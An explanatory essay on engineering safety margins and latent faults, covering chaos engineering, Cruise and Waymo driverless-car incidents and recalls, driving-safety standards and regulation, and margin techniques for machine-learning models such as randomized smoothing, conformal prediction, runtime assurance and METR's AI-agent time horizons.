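A working system contains things its diagrams leave out, such as forgotten settings and undocumented connections. Engineers can look for the effects of these through fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault and watching what happens. Netflix made the practice famous in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

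*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2016) describes how Netflix runs such experiments. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many videos customers start each second, and predict that it will hold steady during a fault. They introduce the fault for a small group of customers, compare them with a similar unaffected group, and stop if the service gets worse.

Combinations are harder to test this way. A request that depends on 100 services has 4,950 possible pairs of failed services, and about 10³⁰ combinations of all sizes. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) adapted a method that uses successful requests to identify which services can replace each other, then tests only the combinations that might disable every known alternative. The method needed about 200 experiments for the request that starts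 the Netflix application.

Injecting a fault into a live system can reveal latent faults that nobody has modelled, if the injected fault triggers them. Removing servers from Microsoft's live gateway at a busy time might have exposed the defect that its unrepresentative load tests missed, and perhaps the weak barriers between partitions. It might also have caused an outage. Engineers therefore begin such experiments with a small share of users, but a small experiment cannot show what happens when the whole system is overloaded.

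Fault injection is a poor choice for live systems that cannot stop safely. In 1986 staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. They had switched off some of the safety systems and put the reactor in an unstable state, and it exploded. Engineers usually inject faults into aircraft systems on test rigs and in simulators rather than in flight, so the results again depend on how realistic the equipment is.

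### Estimating what nobody has thought of

Engineers cannot list conditions they have not imagined, but they can estimate how often new ones will appear. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of events seen

Suppose a company has recorded 2,000 surprising events on the road, and 80 kinds of event have occurred only once. About 4 per cent of future surprises will then be of a kind it has never seen. If the share stays at 4 per cent as the records grow, the company is still a long way from knowing the conditions its cars will meet. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the same idea to software testing, where it helps testers judge how much they would gain by continuing.

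The formula cannot predict what the new events will be or how much harm they will do. It works only if future conditions resemble past ones, which they may not after a software update or a move to another city. It also works only if people record surprises that did no harm. The Lion Air crew who landed safely the day before the first 737 MAX crash, for example, left a crucial step out of their report.

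## How do self-driving cars cope with unusual combinations of conditions?

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over when something unusual happens. The company that runs it relies on the software, on remote staff who can advise the car, and on set limits on the conditions in which the car may be used, such as roads, speeds and weather, which the industry calls the operational design domain. Since 2023, Cruise and Waymo, two companies operating in American cities, have reported cases in which one or more of these protections failed. Many of the conditions involved were ordinary on their own.

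### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the light when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her before it stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching nearly 8 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the taxi moved the second time because its software had misread the impact. The software lost track of the woman just before the taxi hit her, and it classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was supposed to pull out of traffic after a minor side impact to avoid blocking the lane. If the software had registered a frontal collision, the taxi would have stayed where it was. One camera still showed the woman's legs, but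 the software did not identify them as part of a person.

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but it was dangerous after this one. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars that November. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even the lower rate is close to the American rate of road deaths, about 1.1 per 100 million miles in 2013, and this was one fault among an unknown number. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then, so on the company's estimate they had a 5 to 40 per cent chance of meeting such a case in that distance.

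Cruise's first written report to NHTSA didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's self-driving taxis sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a media report about one of these cars. According to a letter from NHTSA, the car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and passed in front of it.

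In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how two pieces of software combined to move cars forward while they were waiting for school buses. An older feature kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could classify a waiting car as being in a school bus's way, and the older feature then moved the car forward. The older feature had been a latent fault, harmless until the new release. Waymo corrected the software on all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025 and reported no collisions.

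The correction dealt with one cause of the behaviour, but the violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

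At least one of the later cases had a different cause. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Waymo (2024) had compared this kind of help to phoning a friend, and said that the car never relies solely on the answer and stays in control throughout. But a car requests help mainly when its software is uncertain, which is also when the software is least able to catch a wrong answer.

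### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours.

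At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number. Replies took longer, and some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

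Cars in different streets are normally loosely coupled, but these shared a queue for assistance. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, few cars wait long. If requests rise by two-thirds, to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant. The stationary cars block the road and can slow the traffic around them, prompting more requests.

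Asking for confirmation was meant to add a margin of safety at each intersection, and it did so as long as few cars needed it. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they would help less in an earthquake or a large fire, when many cars might need help for several reasons at once.

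Unlike an aircraft on the ground, which can stay there, a car has no single action that is safe in every situation. Cruise's taxi should have stayed still, but the waiting Waymos would have done less harm by moving. The software must therefore classify the situation correctly before it can choose a safe response.

### Flooded roads

A company can keep its cars away from conditions it knows they handle badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April.

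Waymo narrowed its operating limits the same day, changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 cars while it worked on a permanent remedy. In May it had to pause service in parts of Texas and Georgia because cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Forecasts can identify days when floods are likely, but seldom which streets will flood.

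### Closed freeway lanes

The same approach failed more clearly on freeways. Waymo's first recall over closed lanes, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 cars. Some had driven past ramp closure signs, and others between traffic cones into lanes where people were working. In the cases involving cones, the software either did not recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding some other hazard.

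The June remedy made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also took more account of planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one. The entries resumed in the autumn. The later events in the table come from Waymo's November filing, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), and from the Associated Press article *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

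| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars enter planned construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents, including three cars on US Route 101 on 5 November |
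| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and Waymo narrows its operating limits |
| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bans driverless Waymos from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars, with no permanent remedy yet |

The police on Interstate 280 were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a break, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back from an accident or debris ahead. Drivers have no sign or lane marking to follow, but most work out that they should stay behind.

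None of the closed-lane incidents in the November filing caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless called them an "imminent hazard", because construction workers and their equipment were in the closed areas. It pointed out that the incidents happened after an earlier restriction and corrective work.

According to the filing, Waymo meant the limits of 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A limit that still allows freeway trips can do this only if the company knows where the closed lanes are or the car recognises them on arrival. Road crews start early, finish late and move their cones, so a list of planned closures will miss some. In those cases the limit depended on the car recognising the cones, and its failure to do so was the original defect. The limit was therefore weakest in the same cases as the software it was meant to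 protect.

The limit of 11 November, which keeps cars off freeways, is cruder but much stronger. The car needs only its map to follow it, and cones put out overnight don't change which roads are freeways. In exchange, Waymo gives up its whole freeway service, and riders have slower trips on city streets. An operating limit gives a reliable margin when the company can check it before the trip using information that doesn't depend on the weak part of the system. Waymo can check "no freeways" this way, but not "no closed lanes" or "no flooded streets".

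Waymo also had little time to learn whether the narrower limits worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, there would be an even chance of three days without one, even if the change had achieved nothing. Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, after the June recall, that repeated failures of this kind cast doubt on how Waymo validates its quick fixes. He also asked why the company had not treated the problems as recalls from the start. The events of November support his first point. Waymo was still right to act quickly, because leaving the limits alone would have been worse, but it should not have kept carrying passengers on freeways while relying on a limit it had hardly tested.

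However, the incidents were not independent. Twelve of the 13 entries in April and May happened on just two days, and three cars entered the same closure on 5 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they reach the same row of cones.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other recall of 19 November came from a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing vehicles then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

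Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* explains that the software recognised the officer's signal but stopped applying it once the officer was out of sight. Three things had to coincide: an officer directing the intersection, traffic that blocked the view, and another vehicle that was also hidden. All three are more likely at a busy intersection, since police direct traffic where it is heavy. Waymo said this was the only collision it had linked to the fault. It finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

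This problem is hard to correct because a car that follows an old signal for too long will block the intersection after the officer has left. Engineers have to decide how long a signal should apply once the officer is out of sight, and whether the car should request help in the meantime.

### How much distance is enough?

Some safety margins in driving have an exact formula. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One of them gives the smallest gap a car should keep from the vehicle in front:

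minimum gap = v<sub>r</sub>t + ½at² + (v<sub>r</sub> + at)² ÷ 2b<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>² ÷ 2b<sub>f</sub>

Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the time the rear car takes to respond. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate, a, during that time. The rear car then brakes at b<sub>r</sub>, the weakest braking anyone may count on, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b<sub>f</sub>. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

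Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour). The rear car responds in half a second, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops within 25 metres. The gap must be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach.

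The result is sensitive to the assumptions, and they can go wrong together.

| Conditions | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 40 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 59 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 57 m |
| Both | 77 m |

If the rear car keeps a 40-metre gap but can brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the stationary car in front at 10.5 metres per second, or about 23 miles per hour. A longer response time adds 16 metres to the required gap, and weaker brakes add 18. Together they add 36 metres, slightly more than the sum, because the car is going faster when it starts to brake.

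The danger can be smaller when the same cause affects both cars. Rain that weakens both cars' brakes by a quarter, to 3 and 6 m/s², requires a gap of only 50 metres, because the front car also takes longer to stop. The gap has to be largest when only the rear car has a problem, such as worn tyres.

If every car follows the RSS rules and the assumptions hold, no car will cause a crash. No test drive can support so strong a claim, but the claim depends mostly on the assumptions. The formula cannot help a car that has not detected the vehicle in front. It also assumes that the front car needs some distance to stop. If that car hits a parked lorry and stops dead, the rear car needs a gap of about 65 metres. Engineers could make cars always leave this gap, but other drivers would keep moving into it. The formula is useful mainly because it makes the choice of margin explicit, so that a regulator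 can argue about a braking figure instead of the word "safe".

In most of the failures in the recalls, the software had misclassified what was in front of the car or what the car was supposed to do. None of the failures was caused by following too closely, and nobody has a formula for misclassification comparable to the one for safe following distance.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers published in 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that arises when nothing has broken but a system's design or performance is inadequate for the situation, as when a camera cannot see through glare. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts.

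In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a specific feature of a situation that sets off a hazardous response in a self-driving car. Examples may include low sun, or low sun combined with a wet road and a white lorry. Engineers look for the weaknesses of each sensor and algorithm, work out which conditions could expose them, and then sort situations into four groups.

| | Does not lead to harm | Can lead to harm |
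|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dark traffic light that the car treats as a four-way stop | Closed freeway lanes, after Waymo's reviews in April and May 2026 |
| **Unknown** | An odd-looking vehicle nobody has tested, which the car passes without trouble | A traffic officer hidden by passing cars, if nobody had tested this before May 2026 |

Engineers try to reduce both known and unknown dangers until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known dangers, they can improve the software, add a sensor or restrict where the car drives, then test whether the change worked. To find unknown dangers, they run varied simulations and long drives, and keep monitoring the cars after release. The company sets its own target for acceptable risk and has to justify it. Test driving alone cannot show that the car meets a strict target, because it would take too many miles.

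The four groups describe Waymo's history on freeways well, but that history also shows a weakness in them. A situation can seem to have moved from dangerous to safe when engineers have corrected only one version of it. After June, "closed freeway lane" was a known condition with a tested remedy, but the remedy did not cover every arrangement of cones, signs and other hazards. A situation's group depends on how finely engineers describe it, and the right level of detail is especially hard to settle for a neural network.

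### What regulators require

Early rules on automated driving set specific tests for narrow functions. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, initially allowed cars to keep their lane by themselves at up to 60 kilometres per hour on suitable roads. Newer rules cover systems that do all the driving, and nobody can write a test for every situation those systems will meet.

In January 2026 a UN working party on automated vehicles agreed on a draft global regulation that relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Authorities would also audit how the manufacturer manages safety, test vehicles on tracks and public roads, and require reports of problems in service. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same one. The Act also provides for inspectors who, like air-accident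 investigators, investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The British government intends to bring the full regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027.

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate in 2013.

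Companies do not need federal approval before putting a driverless system on the road in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the ordinary safety standards, and NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. States decide who may operate. In November, California's power to restrict Waymo's permit brought about a change eight days before the federal recall process recorded it.

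A benchmark based on one careful driver is useful for judging one car's behaviour. It would count against a car that drove past police cars that were weaving across a freeway. It gives little guidance about 800 cars that all need help on the same evening, since no careful driver has that problem. A California law that took effect in July 2026 comes closer to addressing fleet-wide problems. It lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must send that instruction to its fleet within two minutes. Regulators could go further and ask each company to show how many simultaneous requests its remote staff can handle.

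### Safer on average, unsafe together

The largest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crash types with human driving, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92 per cent fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now claims reductions of 95 per cent in serious crashes and 82 per cent in all injury crashes, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

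Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo. There were too few serious crashes to measure that reduction precisely, but the differences for ordinary injury crashes are too large to be explained by chance or by small errors in the figures for human drivers. The study covered city streets, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so it gives no evidence about how safely the cars drive on freeways. Crash rates also would not have revealed the closed-lane problem, because a car that drives through an empty construction zone adds safe miles to its record. The same is true of a car that passes a school bus when no child is crossing.

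Many cars can also fail at once even if the average failure rate is low. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, and each gets stuck on an average of one day in 1,000, so that about one car is stuck each day. If the cars get stuck independently, ten or more will be stuck on the same day only about once in 25,000 years, so a small recovery crew is enough.

If half of these failures share a cause that arises on one day in 1,000 and stops 500 cars, the average is still one car a day, but about every three years 500 cars block the streets together. Even if human taxi drivers got stuck five times as often, they would not all get stuck at once, because they differ in skill, caution and experience. Cars running identical software make the same choice in the same situation. The shared software also means that one correction improves every car, which is why a fleet can become safer than human drivers.

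A passenger can therefore judge the risk of a trip from the average, but a fire chief needs to know how bad the worst evening could be. A company can reduce the harm on such an evening by keeping spare remote staff, limiting how many cars it sends into one district, and alerting all its cars to a closure as soon as the first one meets it. It can also install new software on a few cars first, so that a defect affects fewer of them. But when a company installs a correction gradually, some cars keep the original fault for longer. Waymo took 12 days to bring its school-bus correction to the whole fleet, and the last citation for the original fault came on the tenth day.

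## Can a machine-learning model be given a safety margin?

An engineer can give a beam a safety margin because more load always brings it closer to breaking. Like other software, a machine-learning model has no quantity that works like load, though it gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules. A neural network may classify a photograph correctly in heavy fog but misclassify another because of an odd shadow. A change to the pixels too small for a person to see may also change its answer.

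Researchers have developed partial substitutes for a beam's safety margin. They can guarantee that small changes to the input won't alter a model's answer, let the model give several answers when it is unsure, or have a simpler controller take over when the system nears danger. Users of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, can also assign shorter tasks. Each approach prevents some failures, but unfamiliar combinations of conditions are difficult for all of them.

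### A guaranteed distance around an input

In randomized smoothing, a computer makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. It runs the model on all the copies and returns the most common answer. If nearly all of them get the same answer, a small change to the original image cannot overturn the majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the answer is certain to survive. This distance is the certified radius:

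radius = (σ ÷ 2) × (z(p<sub>A</sub>) − z(p<sub>B</sub>))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p<sub>A</sub> is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p<sub>B</sub> is the probability of the runner-up. The function z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.99) is about 2.33 and z(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

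The formula describes the most fragile model that could have produced those probabilities. The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the original image. In the worst case, a flat boundary between the two answers lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, with 99 per cent of the copies on the same side as the centre. Changing the image moves the whole cloud, and if it moves 2.33 standard deviations straight towards the boundary, half the copies end up on each side and the original answer loses its majority. With noise of 0.5, that distance is 2.33 × 0.5, or 1.16 again. The reliability index for a beam also counts standard deviations between normal conditions and failure, but an engineer has to measure the spread for a beam and can choose it for the model.

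The proof works for a model of any size, but nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so engineers estimate them from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that p<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of 1.37. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.72, so ten times as much computation makes the margin only 25 per cent larger.

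The margin also reduces accuracy, because noise hides details that the model needs. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Correct, and certain to stay so within the radius | Correct on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
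| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These distances are small. Engineers calculate them by putting each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, squaring the changes, adding them up and taking the square root. A radius of 1.0 allows one value to go from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values to change by 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values. Brightening all of them by one step would be imperceptible, but it covers a distance of about 1.5, which is outside the radius of 1.16. The model's answer would probably stay the same, but the guarantee would no longer cover it.

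Real changes are often much larger. A road sign turned by a few degrees or a raindrop on the lens can alter thousands of pixels by many steps each. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that the usual form of smoothing guarantees the same distance in every direction, and describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes. A different shape could allow larger changes in brightness, for instance, but engineers would have to know which changes to allow for.

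A certified answer can also be wrong. If a model mistakes a row of traffic cones for an open lane in nearly every noisy copy of an image, the mistake has a large certified radius. Randomized smoothing therefore gives little protection against the closed lanes and hidden police officers that caused trouble for Waymo, although it is a good defence against an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image.

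### A set of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction lets a model return several possible answers and guarantees how often the right one is among them. For example, a model might estimate the probabilities that an object ahead of a car is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a post, and engineers might want its set of answers to include the right label at least 80 per cent of the time.

Engineers take nine labelled images that the model did not train on, known as the calibration set. Each image's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label, so a high score means a bad prediction. In order, the scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. The engineers use the eighth, 0.60, as a threshold. For each new image, the prediction set includes every label whose score would be 0.60 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least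 40 per cent. If a new image gets 48 per cent for a pedestrian, 45 per cent for a cyclist and 7 per cent for a post, the set contains the pedestrian and the cyclist. The car can then behave in a way that is safe for both.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to rank in any position from first to tenth. In eight of those positions, it is no higher than the threshold, so the right label is in the set 80 per cent of the time. This is true even if the model's probabilities are poor, although a poor model needs larger sets.

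For n calibration images, the general rule is:

rank of the threshold score = (n + 1) × target hit rate, rounded up

With nine images, a target of 95 per cent would require the tenth score, which does not exist, so the set has to include every label. A target of 99 per cent needs at least 99 images, and a target of one miss in a million needs almost a million. Strict targets therefore need about as much data here as in ordinary testing.

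The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose one image in ten shows a night scene, and the set contains the right label for 84 per cent of daytime images but 44 per cent of night images. The overall rate is still 80 per cent. If the car starts driving mainly at night, with nine night images for every daytime one, the rate falls to 48 per cent even though the model has not changed.

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which means that the new cases and the calibration cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) note in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that the guarantee can fail without it. The conditions that cause rare failures are likely to break exchangeability, since a calibration set may contain no example of them.

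A given change in conditions can lower the hit rate only so far. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to training language models, gives this limit as the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the change alters the probability of any event. In the driving example, the share of night images rises from 10 to 90 per cent, a distance of 80 points, so the guaranteed rate falls from 80 per cent to zero. The actual rate of 48 per cent is well above that. *C-GRPO* likewise reports rates well above the guaranteed one for a model calibrated on school mathematics and tested on much harder science questions. But after a large change the guaranteed rate can be so low that exceeding it proves little, and nobody can calculate it for conditions they have not foreseen.

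A change in conditions can also make the sets too cautious. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), ranges meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time contained it 94.6 per cent of the time after the data became less variable, and they were about 18 per cent wider than necessary. If the change had been reversed, with the data becoming more variable, the rate would have fallen to about 84 per cent.

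Severe shifts occur in practice. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of Covid-19, measured the gap between old and new scores on a scale where 1 means no overlap. In the tasks with catastrophic failures, the gap was between 0.68 and 0.96.

Engineers can recalibrate once they have labelled examples of the new conditions. Siahkali and colleagues propose a method to use until then, which treats the model's predictions as provisional labels and adjusts the threshold to allow for errors in them. In tests on standard image collections, this reduced the loss, though the sets grew larger. The method is still risky when the model makes wrong predictions with high confidence, because the provisional labels are then wrong too.

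### A simpler controller that can take over

Engineers can also leave the model as it is and limit what it can do. In runtime assurance, the model normally controls the machine while a separate monitor checks how close the machine is to danger. If the machine gets too close, a simpler backup controller takes over. Engineers can test and analyse the monitor and the backup by ordinary methods, so they do not have to prove that the model is safe.

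The backup must take over while it can still prevent the accident. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a line it must not cross. It takes half a second to switch to the backup controller and can then slow down at 4 m/s². It covers 10 metres during the switch and 50 while stopping. If its position reading could be wrong by 5 metres, the backup must take over at least 65 metres from the line. A tailwind that reduces the braking to 3 m/s² raises this to 82 metres. Engineers therefore need to know the line's position, the measurement error, the switching time and the backup's performance in the worst conditions they intend to allow.

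The best-known system of this kind in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, guards against mistakes by human pilots. The US Air Force began installing it in its F-16 fighters in 2014. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. Just before a standard recovery would come too late, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. Its designers made it wait that long because pilots would distrust a system that kept interrupting normal flying. It has saved at least ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness.

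The same arrangement can guard a neural network. In 2020 Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated it with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The system stayed safe despite defects in the network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) analyses a harder case, a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with another. The backup would keep the network's aircraft inside a permitted area and prevent a collision. The distance at which it must act depends on how sharply the other aircraft might turn or change speed. The plan includes flights in which a scripted program replaces the network, so that testers can put the backup in chosen situations without waiting for the network to make a mistake. The plan also leaves enough space for a safety pilot to recover if the backup fails.

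Runtime assurance works well for the F-16 because height, speed and terrain can be measured without a learned model. It would be much less effective at keeping a car out of closed freeway lanes, because the monitor would depend on recognising the cones, as Waymo's narrower operating limits do. Runtime assurance also needs a reliably safe backup action, such as pulling up when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, and a car doesn't have one.

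Taking control can itself be dangerous, as it was with MCAS on the 737 MAX. A backup that seldom acts also needs regular tests, like any standby pump.

### How reliable are AI agents on long tasks?

An AI agent that writes software or runs experiments has no obvious physical boundary, but it fails more often as tasks get longer. A user can therefore create a margin by assigning tasks shorter than the longest ones the agent can usually complete. METR, a research non-profit in California, has published the best-known estimates of how success depends on task length.

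METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Skilled people first complete the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their average time on each task is used as its length. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, since an agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

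In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and about 3 hours at 80 per cent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, puts the 80 per cent figure at 4 hours. The table extends a logistic curve through each pair of figures. Everything below the 80 per cent row is an extrapolation, and the 16-hour figure is at the edge of what METR can measure.

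| Required success rate | Longest task, if 80% means 3 hours | Longest task, if 80% means 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 14 seconds | 1 minute |

On the first curve, raising the success rate from 50 to 99 per cent means making the task about 250 times shorter. That ratio is roughly equivalent to a factor of safety, which is only 1.5 for most aircraft structures. The ratio is so large because task length is a poor predictor of failure, as an agent can fail at some short tasks and still complete some long ones.

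METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1 per cent of the tasks were impossible, for example, even a perfect agent could not score above 99 per cent. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar upward trend over time, but that trend would not show how long they are now.

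The shape of the curve is another problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. The 99 per cent estimates fall within that range, so the true figure could be several times longer or shorter than four minutes. Under the simpler assumption that the agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, the figure would be about 14 minutes.

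The estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR's results are becoming more sensitive to modelling assumptions as models succeed at more of its tasks. Correcting one mistake lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

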